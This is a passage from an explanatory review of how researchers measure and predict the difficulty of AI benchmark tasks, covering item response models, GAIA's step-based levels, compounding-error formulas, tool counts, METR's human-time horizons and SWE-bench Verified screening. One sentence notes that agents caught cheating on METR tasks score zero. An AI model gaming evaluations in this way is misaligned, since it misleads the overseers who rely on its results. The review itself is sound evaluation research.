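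To describe such differences, Luo and colleagues use a latent-space item response model. It places every model and every question at a point on a map, and the chance of success falls with the distance between them:

log(p / (1 − p)) = θ + β − distance

Here β is the question's easiness, or its Rasch difficulty with the sign reversed. Suppose two models have equal abilities, and θ + β is 1 for each of two questions. The first model lies 0.5 from question A and 1.5 from question B, and the second lies 1.5 from A and 0.5 from B. The first model then has a 62% chance of answering A correctly and a 38% chance on B, and the second model's chances are the reverse. Neither question is harder in general, so no single ranking by difficulty can be right for both models.

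The map can't forecast the result for a new question, because the method positions each question using the answers models gave to it. A forecaster would have to predict the position from the question's features, and knowing what the positions mean would help. Luo and colleagues found that a set of 250 yes-or-no questions about following directions formed two separate clusters, one containing the 145 questions whose correct answer was "No" and the other the 105 whose correct answer was "Yes". Some models did better on questions with one answer than on questions with the other.

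The effect can be large. Two versions of the Mistral 7B model got nearly the same number right on 250 questions about humorous changes to names, but one was about 30 percentage points more accurate when the correct option was A, and the other about 35 points more accurate when it was C. Another two models differed by 14 correct answers in total, and removing the estimated effect of preferences for particular options moved their ranks hundreds of places in opposite directions.

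Some of this comes from how evaluators score the answers. In a separate test of 18 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues compared two scoring methods. One selects the option whose text the model assigns the highest probability, and the other selects the option whose label, such as A or B, has the highest probability. Questions with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when evaluators scored by label. An apparent difference in skill between two models may therefore partly reflect how they respond to a format.

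### The same question in another language

Translation provides another test, because it changes a problem's wording but not its mathematics. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran 102 models on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted a separate Rasch model for each language. If the mathematics alone determined difficulty, the problems would rank in nearly the same order of difficulty in every language.

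The average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50. It was highest for related languages, such as German and Russian (0.72), and was only 0.19 for French and Telugu. A problem's rank varied between languages by a standard deviation of 48.5 places on average, compared with about 72 if the orders were unrelated. The most stable problem varied by 2.8 places and the least stable by 91.8. On general-knowledge questions in seven languages, answered by 103 models, the average correlation was 0.52, and the order of science and medicine questions changed less between languages than the order of other questions.

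Dhar and colleagues used the most stable problems to put each language on the same scale as English, and traced the remaining shifts in difficulty to particular problems. The instability therefore isn't a uniform penalty for less common languages, which would make every problem harder and leave their order unchanged. Translation errors could explain some of the shifts, and gaps in a model's vocabulary could explain others. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, so larger models, which usually handle more languages, might show smaller shifts.

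A single difficulty score per problem still worked well for ranking models. Dhar and colleagues used Rasch difficulties to select the more informative half of the mathematics problems. The ranking of models on that half had a median correlation of 0.97 with their ranking on the full set, even for models not used in the selection.

### What several ratings can correct

A profile can account for differences between models that come from the skills it measures. Suppose a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on four scales. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 will probably fail because its second ability is too low. A model with abilities of 1, 4, 2 and 2 has the same average, but its second ability matches the demand, so it has about an even chance on that scale. A forecast based on a single difficulty and a single average ability would be the same for both models. Zhou and colleagues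 found such differences in the profiles they measured. Knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models, including small ones, have an advantage on the logical and quantitative scales.

When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answer options of 200 questions, GPT-4o's new ratings agreed with the old ones at 0.92. Good ratings should be stable in this way, since the order of the options doesn't change the skill a question requires. But such ratings can't explain why one Mistral model succeeds when the answer is A and fails when it is C. A forecaster could add the position of the correct answer as a feature, but the forecasts might then depend on a quirk of the test format that disappears in real use.

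Language raises a similar problem. None of the 18 scales measures how well a model knows Telugu, so a faithful translation should receive nearly the same ratings as the original. Zhou and colleagues note that two similar wordings of a question would also typically get the same levels, even though they can lead a model to different answers.

The scales also describe only what is in the prompt. An agent repairing a code library chooses which files to open, reads error messages and may recover from a mistake. None of the 16,108 questions involves such choices. The Volume scale comes closest to measuring the length of an agentic task, but it reflects the time a competent person would need under ideal conditions. A missing software package or a misleading error message at step 20 would not affect a rating based on the original request.

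## GAIA's levels, set by counting steps and tools

An agent often has to look things up, open files and combine what it finds. The simplest way to measure this work is to count the steps and tools it takes. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) did this in *GAIA* for 466 questions of the kind people might give an AI assistant. Each question has one short correct answer, such as a number or a name, which the question writers made sure did not appear online in plain text. Finding the answer usually takes web browsing, and sometimes running code or opening a spreadsheet, an image or a recording.

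### How a question gets its level

The person who wrote each GAIA question also answered it, recording each step they took and each tool they used. Mialon and colleagues sorted the questions into three levels based on these records.

| Level | Steps | Tools | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No more than 5 | None, or at most one | 146 |
| 2 | Roughly 5 to 10 | A combination of different tools | 245 |
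| 3 | Any number | Any number | 75 |

GAIA applied the rules loosely. A question with fewer than ten steps could go into Level 3 if it needed complicated web navigation, so the levels also reflect some human judgement of difficulty.

One Level 1 question asks how many people actually enrolled in a clinical trial on the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients, which ran from January to May 2018, according to the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The annotator recorded eight steps:

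1. Search for "nih" on Google.
2. Click the top link, to nih.gov.
3. Search that site for "h pylori acne".
4. Click "More" and select "Clinical Trials".
5. Click the result about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that the dates match.
7. Open the tabular view.
8. Scroll down to the actual enrolment, which is 90.

The only tool was a web browser. The eight steps exceed the Level 1 limit of five, so the Level 1 rating must be based on the use of a single tool or a judgement that the steps were easy.

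### Success by level, 2023 to 2026

The best system at GAIA's release was GPT-4 with plugins that the researchers chose by hand for each question. It solved 30% of Level 1 and none of Level 3. Two years later, *GAIA Benchmark*, a page of Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard, listed 23 runs of 2025 models on the 165 validation questions, whose answers are public. The success rate fell from each level to the next in 20 runs. In the other three, it was higher on one level than on the level before, but still lower on Level 3 than on Level 1.

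Agents have improved greatly since then. *Agent Behavior as Code* (2026) gives results for the strongest general-purpose agent on the same leaderboard, and *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) gives them for Leni, a commercial agent. The official GAIA leaderboard uses 301 other questions with private answers. Its top entry in June 2026 was an agent from CustomGPT.ai.

The table's last column shows how well the level alone predicts which questions each solver gets right, calculated from the success rates and the number of questions at each level.

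| Solver | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | AUC from level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People checking the questions, 2023 | 94% | 92% | 87% | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 with plugins, 2023 | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0.73 |
| Average of 23 runs, 2025 | 51% | 42% | 28% | 0.58 |
| Strongest general-purpose agent | 82% | 73% | 65% | 0.58 |
| Leni, 2026 | 83% | 76% | 58% | 0.61 |
| CustomGPT.ai, June 2026 | 98% | 92% | 88% | 0.64 |

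The levels have stayed in order of difficulty, but a forecaster who knows only a question's level does little better than guessing whether a recent agent will solve it. Most of the variation in difficulty is between questions at the same level. The scaffold can matter more than the level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a high reasoning budget solved 64% of the validation questions with one scaffold and 36% with another. That 28-point gap is larger than the gap between Levels 1 and 3 in the average run.

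The gap between Levels 1 and 3 is 10 percentage points for the top entry, down from 24 in the average 2025 run. In log-odds, though, the gap has grown from about 1.0 to 1.9, so Level 3 has not become as easy as Level 1. The 1.9 figure is uncertain because it depends on only eight wrong answers. The company's own post, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), reports one more correct Level 3 answer, which would lower the figure to 1.6. Results on the validation set are no more certain, because it has only 26 Level 3 questions. Leni's 58% there has a 95% interval of 39% to 75%.

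*Agent Behavior as Code* also tested an agent on an augmented version of GAIA with 378 questions. The agent solved 62%, 58% and 58% of the questions at the three levels, so the levels barely predicted its success rate.

Leaderboards report success by level, which combines the number of steps, the number of tools and the researchers' judgement. The annotators' counts would make it possible to analyse success by steps and by tools separately. Mialon and colleagues don't report that analysis, but they do compare the counts with the time annotators took, which correlated with the number of steps and less clearly with the number of tools.

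### Why errors should compound

Suppose an agent succeeds at each step with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing n steps is then

S = pⁿ

At 99% a step, an agent completes 90% of 10-step tasks and 37% of 100-step tasks. Solving for n gives the length at which success falls to a chosen rate S:

n = ln S / ln p

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the chance of completing a task falls to 50% at 69 steps. At 99.9%, it takes 693 steps, so removing nine-tenths of the errors makes the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. The same sensitivity makes forecasting harder, because a forecaster who estimates per-step success at 99.5% when it is really 99% will predict 61% success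 on 100-step tasks instead of 37%.

GAIA's levels allow a rough check of the formula, under which ln S is proportional to the number of steps. The ratio of ln S at Level 3 to ln S at Level 1 should therefore be the same for every agent, but it is 1.9 for the average 2025 run, 3.0 for Leni and 6.0 for the top entry. If the top entry's ratio had also been 1.9, given its Level 1 score, it would have solved about 96% of Level 3 instead of 88%. Chance may explain part of the difference in ratios, since Leni and the top entry got few questions wrong, but several of the formula's assumptions are also doubtful.

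### What breaks the formula

If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors, its effective success rate per step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 95% and r at 80%, the effective rate is 99%, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. Such repairs are common. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) examined 1,000 attempts at 200 tasks, some from GAIA, and found incorrect steps in successful attempts as well as failed ones. Leni changed its plan on about 38% of GAIA questions, mostly because a source had failed.

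Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model has a 99.9% chance of success on each of nine steps and a 60% chance on a tenth, its chance of completing the task is 59%, almost the same as its chance on the hard step alone. Some GAIA puzzles need no tools and few recorded steps, which puts them in Level 1. One asks which piece of a Rubik's cube is missing, given a list of clues. GPT-4 got it wrong, and Mialon and colleagues note that such puzzles were hard for other assistants too.

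A question may have several routes to its answer. If an agent has two independent routes, each with a 60% chance of success, and can tell when the first has failed, its overall chance is 84%. An agent may also find a shortcut. One GAIA question asks for the city where a museum keeps certain insect specimens from Vietnam, and GPT-4 found the answer with a single search because the title of a catalogue named the city. Without a browser, GPT-4 still solved some questions for which the annotators had browsed the web, mostly because it had memorised the facts they looked up.

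The step count therefore describes one annotator's route and depends on what that annotator considers a step. In the clinical trial question, clicking "More" and selecting "Clinical Trials" is one step, and checking the dates is another. An agent that went straight to the trial registry would skip the first four steps.

Finally, the formula can hold for each task and still fail for the benchmark as a whole. Suppose an agent's success rate per step is 99% on half of the tasks and 90% on the other half. It would complete 63% of 10-step tasks and 47% of 20-step tasks, but a single rate fitted to the 10-step tasks would predict 39% for the longer ones. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a flattening decline like this can occur whether the risk of failure within each task is falling, constant or rising. Repeated runs can help tell these cases apart. If the tasks differ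 greatly in difficulty, two runs of the same task will usually both succeed or both fail.

### Whose steps to count

Counting the agent's own steps would avoid relying on an annotator, but the count is available only after a run, and it includes some steps caused by failures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) defines a task's length as the smallest number of effective actions an optimal agent would need. Researchers usually don't know that minimum, so they use the length of a good reference solution instead.

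*InteractiveWorld* (2026) compared task length with success rates on 120 tasks from six families, each attempted by eight models. Longer tasks had lower success rates. It measured each task's length relative to the shortest and longest reference solutions in its family, so that a family of long, hard tasks could not create the trend by itself. *APPSim-Bench* (2026) found the same trend for phone apps, using human-annotated steps. GPT-5 solved 44% of tasks with up to five steps, 31% of those with six to ten, and 14% of longer ones. Success rates fell across these three groups for every model tested.

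Both still compare different tasks. A longer task may also involve a less familiar app or more information to remember, and any difficulty these add would be attributed to the number of steps. As with Embretson's matrix puzzles, the solution is to build tasks that differ in only one feature.

### Lengthening a task and changing little else

Sinha and colleagues reduced a long task to repeated lookup and addition. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, it receives a word, looks up its number and adds that to a running total. It needs no outside knowledge or plan, so the researchers could lengthen the task without adding a new kind of work.

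The seven models tested had 4 to 32 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even for the best, Qwen3-32B, the chance of a run with no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would still be 86% after 15 turns.

Every turn required the same operation, yet accuracy on individual turns fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's previous answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. Even when all the previous answers were correct, smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so the longer history was one cause. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, even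 though each turn was scored only on whether the model had updated the previous total correctly. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for this tendency of a model to make more errors when its own earlier errors are in the history. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect.

Self-conditioning violates the assumption that steps are independent, and it may also occur in real tasks. Sinha and colleagues read the annotations of failed GAIA attempts and estimated that about 20% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, though they note that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

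The number of steps did not fully determine difficulty even here. Models were almost perfect at looking up numbers or adding pairs of numbers when they did only one of these, and most errors came from having to do both while keeping track of the total. The linear logistic test model leaves out this kind of interaction between operations unless a researcher adds it. Splitting the same number of additions across more or fewer turns also changed the results, and the effect differed between models.

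Reasoning models handled far longer tasks. When they received all the words in one turn, GPT-5 reached 80% accuracy on sums of 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet on 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 120. Under the formula, these lengths correspond to per-step success rates of 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.81%. A difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in per-step success thus produces an 18-fold difference in length.

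*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) used a task closer to an agent's work. The agent follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next, so it cannot plan the route in advance. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded with two or four links and 87% of the time with eight. From that, the formula predicts 75% for 16 links, but the model managed 13%. None of the nine models succeeded more than a third of the time with 16 links, though they are all small or old by current standards, and the results suggest only about 15 attempts at each length.

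Across this task and three simpler ones, a decline of the form pⁿ fitted better than a straight line or a sudden drop in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Even so, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third. When Mittal shortened the history the model could see on the three simpler tasks, keeping the number of operations the same, success fell faster with length. Sinha and colleagues had found that a shorter history helped, but their task requires only the latest total, so cutting the history removes old errors and nothing useful. Mittal's cuts may have removed earlier reasoning that the model still needed.

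### Tools needed and tools offered

GAIA counts the tools the annotator used. Most experiments instead vary how many tools the agent can choose from, which can change while the task stays the same. *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 families of office tasks, such as deciding whether to escalate an overdue case. The request, the correct answer and the necessary tools stay fixed within each family. The study tested 21 configurations, each a model with particular scaffold settings.

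Raising the number of visible tools from 8 to 128 lowered success by 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 9.9 to 14.6). Most of this drop came from a limit of 1,024 tokens per response. With a long list of tools, some models used up the limit before making any calls. In the six most affected configurations, success fell by 43.7 points, but by only 2.7 when Xu and colleagues raised the limit sixteenfold. The extra tools were also easy to rule out, because the instructions identified the right ones.

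Choosing the right tool can be harder when nothing identifies it. In *HumanMCP* (2026), Gemini 2.0 Flash picked the correct tool 98% of the time from a list of 10 and 88% of the time from a list of 100. Training can reverse the effect of adding tools. When *TimeART* (2026) increased the number of tools for analysing time series from 5 to 21, the accuracy of an untrained 8-billion-parameter model fell from 43% to 40%, while that of a model trained to use the tools rose from 49% to 57%. The number of available tools can therefore have a positive weight for one agent and a negative weight for another.

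Outside such experiments, a larger number of tools may simply indicate a harder task. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) grouped computer tasks by how many special-purpose tools were available for each. Success tended to fall as the number rose, even for agents that could use only the screen. A forecaster could still use the count to predict difficulty on that benchmark, but removing tools would not make those tasks easier.

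Xu and colleagues also varied how many calls a task requires by placing the same facts behind a chain of records, each pointing to the next.

| Required calls | Success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91.2% |
| 6 | 87.5% |
| 14 | 85.0% |
| 30 | 0.0% |

From 2 to 14 calls, success fell as if each additional call had about a 99.4% chance of succeeding. At that rate, 77% of attempts would have succeeded at 30 calls. None did, because the attempts ran out of tokens. Of the 80 attempts at that length, 69 exceeded the total budget of 128,000 tokens, and none made more than 23 calls.

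*Odysseys* (2026) found a similar effect on 200 long web tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of them perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200. The evaluator sets the step limit before the first run, so a forecaster can compare it with the length of the reference solution to identify tasks an agent is unlikely to finish within the limit.

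## Human completion time and messiness in METR's tasks

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research non-profit, measures how hard a task is for an AI agent by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Unlike a step count, which depends on how the worker divides up the task, working time has the same unit for every task.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) uses 170 tasks from three collections. One has 66 single actions that take 1 to 30 seconds, such as choosing the file most likely to contain a password. HCAST has 97 tasks, mostly in software, that take one minute to 30 hours, and RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours each.

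METR paid professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the longer tasks in the same environment as the agents, with bonuses for success and speed. Its own staff did the single-action tasks. A task's length t is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so successful attempts of 20 and 80 minutes give a length of 40 minutes.

Each agent then attempts each task about eight times. METR fits this curve to its successes and failures:

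log(p / (1 − p)) = β (log h − log t)

This resembles the Rasch model, with log h as the agent's ability and log t as the task's difficulty. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%, and the slope β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. Because the difficulty comes from human completion times and not from agents' results, it is available before any agent runs, and testing another agent doesn't change it.

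*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) quotes METR's estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on 59-minute tasks and an 80% chance on 15-minute tasks. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so the slope β is log 4 / log(59/15), or about 1. With a slope of 1, the odds of success are 59 divided by the task's length in minutes.

| Task | Human time | Odds | Chance of success |
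|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 59 | 98% |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 6.6 | 87% |
| Write a script that converts data to another format | 56 minutes | 1.05 | 51% |
| Speed up a program for testing trading strategies | 8 hours | 0.12 | 11% |

### How much of the difficulty time explains

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the models and compared it with the logarithm of human completion time. They report the share of variance explained as 83% in one place and about 80% in another. Forecasts of exam questions' difficulty based on their text rarely came close to that.

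But the longest task takes about 100,000 times as long as the shortest. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved all of the single actions (such as choosing a file), 58% of HCAST and 4% of RE-Bench (about a day of research engineering per task). Knowing which collection a task came from therefore already lets you predict much of the difference in success, as school grade did for reading questions.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses the results of 26 AI models on this suite with an explanatory item response model. The item response model calculates a task's difficulty from its human completion time, plus one error term for the task and another for its family of similar tasks. The curve relating difficulty to log time can bend, whereas METR's formula makes it a straight line.

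They draw the line that difficulty would follow if log time explained half of its variance, as a yardstick for a useful predictor. They judge time to be a strong predictor over the whole suite, but the curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 3-minute one. A model needs much less improvement to move from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The bending curve also predicted results on withheld task families better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures, mainly because of older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

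Part of the flat stretch may come from the way METR timed people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time makes the task longer without making the work harder.

Human completion time also predicts average success rates better than it predicts success on single tasks. When one model attempts the same task several times, the runs sometimes all succeed or all fail. If METR's curve gave the right probability of success for every task, this would happen in about 60% of these sets of runs, but Nguyen and Fithian found that it happened in 83%. Tasks with a 50% forecast therefore often include some that the agent nearly always solves and others that it nearly always fails.

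### When nobody has been timed

METR had no successful timed attempt for 21 tasks in the 2025 suite, so its researchers estimated the lengths from informal trial runs and the times of similar tasks. In the larger suite, 29% of the lengths are estimates. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks, which are the most expensive to time. METR timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that last eight hours or more.

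METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, checked the estimates against tasks that people later completed. About 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Single timed attempts were only slightly more accurate, with 80% within a factor of about three. Under the note's error model, 80% of averages of four attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6.

For an agent with a slope of 1, a fourfold error in a task's estimated length changes the forecast odds of success fourfold. If the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, the forecast should have been 80% if the task really takes a quarter of the estimated time, or 20% if it takes four times as long.

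The recorded times for the longest tasks may also be biased, but METR's publications differ on the direction. The 2026 note argues that these times are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Kwa and colleagues suspected that they were too short, because METR discards failed attempts, and fewer than half of the attempts at many long tasks succeeded.

The choice of people to time can matter more than either bias. Kwa and colleagues compared maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories with outside contractors on issues from that repository, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue, adding simple comments to ten Python files, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 93. For an agent with a horizon of 39 minutes (o1's at the time) and a slope of 1, the predicted chance of success is 89% using the maintainer's time and 30% using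 the contractor's. No model succeeded in 30 attempts. Across the issues, contractors' times matched the models' results better than maintainers' times did, probably because agents, like contractors, start without knowing the repository.

### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues noticed that agents did worse than their curves predicted on tasks that resembled untidy real work. To measure this, two contractors and a researcher checked the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks for 16 messiness factors.

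| Aspect of the task | Factors that count as messy |
|---|---|
| Origin | It comes from real work and nobody has simplified it; it has an unusual constraint or property that makes it harder |
| Mistakes and resources | It uses up a limited resource; the starting state is hard to restore; an early mistake can permanently lower the score |
| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself; it is hard to tell what caused an effect; an opponent exploits weak play; several things need coordinating in real time |
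| Scoring | Scoring isn't fully automatic; some criteria are unstated; the result must serve an implied purpose; the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer |
| Extra demands | The agent must seek out information, modify its own code or build itself a tool, or improve its general performance |

Each factor present adds one point. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas Kwa and colleagues say that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

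METR then compared each task's observed success rate with the rate predicted from its length. Each additional point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points relative to the prediction, and the messiness score explained 25% of the variance in these differences. A task with a messiness score of 6 would therefore have a success rate about 23 percentage points lower than a task of the same length with average messiness.

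The measured effect probably overstates how well messiness would predict results for other models. The researchers chose factors they expected to trouble the agents of the time and measured the effect on the same suite, without holding out any tasks. Kwa and colleagues warn that the adjustment may work less well for much older or newer models.

They also made one task messier. In the original, the agent has to find how many tasks the best agent completed according to "the AR report", which is somewhere in a set of folders. In the new version, the folder and file names are meaningless and the question no longer names the report. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes. With a slope of 1, that should have cut o1's success rate from 34% to 19%, but it rose to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the words "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name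 "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. There were only about a hundred runs across both versions, so the rise could be partly luck, but the results show no sign of the predicted fall.

### Looking for what time leaves over

Models tend to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, so the errors in METR's time-based forecasts are not pure noise. Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models after allowing for task length. Errors in the recorded times could cause some of this correlation, since a task with an overstated length looks easy for every model. Features of the tasks that a forecaster could record may also contribute.

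In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a researcher looked for such features in the newer suite. The researcher placed GPT-5.4 inside the environment of each HCAST and RE-Bench task, with the same tools as an agent, and had it judge about 25 properties, nearly all yes-or-no. These included whether the task resembled those that AI companies train on, whether the agent could check its exact score easily and without limit, whether known approaches were enough, and whether mistakes were easy to undo.

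For each task, the researcher calculated a residual by subtracting the observed success rate from the rate predicted from human time, and averaged it over two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.5 and 4.6). A positive residual means the task was harder for AI than expected from its length. For each property, the researcher then calculated its correlation with the residual, the difference in average residual between tasks with and without the property, and how often the property correctly indicated whether a task was easier or harder than predicted.

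The author had named three composite properties in advance as the most promising. One combined an easy way to check progress with no need for new ideas. Another applied when the agent could improve its score gradually using known approaches, or when the solution was routine. Their effects were small, one went in the wrong direction, and the confidence intervals were wide. In a larger set of properties, only whether known approaches were sufficient had a significant effect in the expected direction, and that effect was barely significant on one of the three measures.

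The author called the approach unpromising but believes that agents are much better at some kinds of task than others. He or she suggests several reasons why the analysis may have missed this. All the tasks are automatically graded and most are in software, so they may be too similar to show these differences. GPT-5.4 did not have access to reference solutions, which would have shown how much new thinking a task required. Yes-or-no answers lose detail, and some definitions were vague. Agents caught cheating score zero, even on tasks they could have solved honestly.

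METR's messiness score had more success, perhaps because it adds up 16 human judgements, while the LessWrong analysis mostly tested properties separately. The models also differed. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so it solved most tasks in the suite and there were fewer failures to explain.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed a simpler curve for METR's 2025 data. It assumes that an agent has the same risk of failing during every minute of human work, however far it has got. Statisticians call this risk the hazard. If it is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

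S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The time horizon h is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. This is the formula for compounding errors, with human minutes in place of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon is 32% of the 50% horizon (log 0.8 / log 0.5). METR had measured 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

With a horizon of 59 minutes, Ord's curve gives a 90% chance of success on a 9-minute task, and METR's gives 87%. On an 8-hour task, Ord's gives 0.4% and METR's gives 11%. Ord judged that the two curves fitted about equally well and preferred his own, which has fewer parameters. If his curve is right, long tasks probably consist of many parts that must all succeed, and agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

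In early 2026, Fergus Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task goes on. The hazard is constant if the curve's shape parameter is 1 and falls over time if it is below 1. Hamilton got values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that agents probably don't have a constant hazard.

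Zhao disputes this conclusion too, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve (a possibility Ord had noted in 2025), and tests it with repeated runs. If the hazard within each task is constant, an agent should succeed twice in a row on 30-minute tasks as often as it succeeds once on 60-minute tasks, even if some tasks are riskier than others. In the original suite, all five of the strongest models succeeded twice in a row more often than that. Zhao takes this as evidence that the risk rises as a task goes on, or that difficulty for agents grows faster than human time. Results on the larger suite were less consistent. When Zhao used only tasks with timed attempts, none of the ten strongest models succeeded twice in a row clearly more often than a constant hazard would predict. The test assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length.

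Several curves predict new results about equally well. In a 2026 note, METR withheld one task family at a time and found that the Weibull curve did about as well as METR's own, while a version of METR's curve with one slope for all models did best. METR's curve can also give a model a shorter estimated horizon when the model does better on easy tasks. Changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowers its estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve becomes steeper without those failures.

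### From fitted difficulty to human time

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, estimating human time from models' results. It fits an item response model, which gives each task a difficulty and a slope, to results on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, the fitted difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. A good fit over such a wide range of human times doesn't rule out the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found.

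Liu and colleagues then used the line to estimate human times on the other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of security challenges that records how long the first human team took to solve each one, 92.3% of the estimates were between half and twice the recorded time. The estimates explained 45% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.67. This test excluded challenges that no model had solved. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates rose with the rough time brackets that developers had assigned to the repairs.

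These estimates need results from models on each new task, so they can't replace a forecast made before any attempt. Liu and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimate human time from the task descriptions alone, which a designer could do in advance. On Cybench, the two models ranked the tasks roughly correctly but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together to separate the longer repairs well.

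### The price of human time

Liu and colleagues object that timing people is expensive and hard to repeat for every new benchmark. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. At $143.61 an hour, their figure for a software engineer, those attempts would cost about $363,000, or roughly $2,500 for each of the 148 timed tasks. On CWE-bench, the 44 rollouts used to fit each task's difficulty cost about $78. METR's suite includes much longer tasks, but timing people is clearly a poor way to save money on rollouts. Forecasters with that goal have to use estimated times and accept larger errors.

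The more basic objection is that human time measures difficulty for humans. Ord notes that rote mathematics can take a person a very long time and an AI almost none, while AIs fail some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly. Such mismatches are limited in METR's suite because most tasks are software work that an agent can do by typing commands.

Human time predicts AI success less well outside METR's own tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other benchmarks, some of which had only approximate human times. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on questions about videos. They also cite a 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

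## Unclear requests and scattered fixes in repository issues

Benchmark authors can write clear instructions, but people who report software bugs often leave things out. SWE-bench collects such reports, called issues, from 12 Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent receives an issue and the project's code from before the fix, and edits the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and checks whether the agent fixed the issue, while the second already passes and checks whether the agent broke anything else.

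### What 93 developers thought of the tasks

Some SWE-bench tasks were nearly impossible because of how the issue or the tests were written. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove them. Ninety-three Python developers rated 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers for each task. They rated from 0 to 3 how badly the issue was underspecified and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that OpenAI should discard the task. The developers also estimated how long an engineer would need to decide on a fix and write it, assuming nothing was wrong with the task.

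OpenAI kept the most severe of the three developers' ratings on each question. Under this rule, 38.3% of the tasks were flagged for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for unfair tests, and 68.3% failed the screening overall. These shares are high partly because one strict rater was enough to reject a task. If the developers had judged independently, each would have needed to flag only about 15% of issues and 27% of tests to produce the first two shares.

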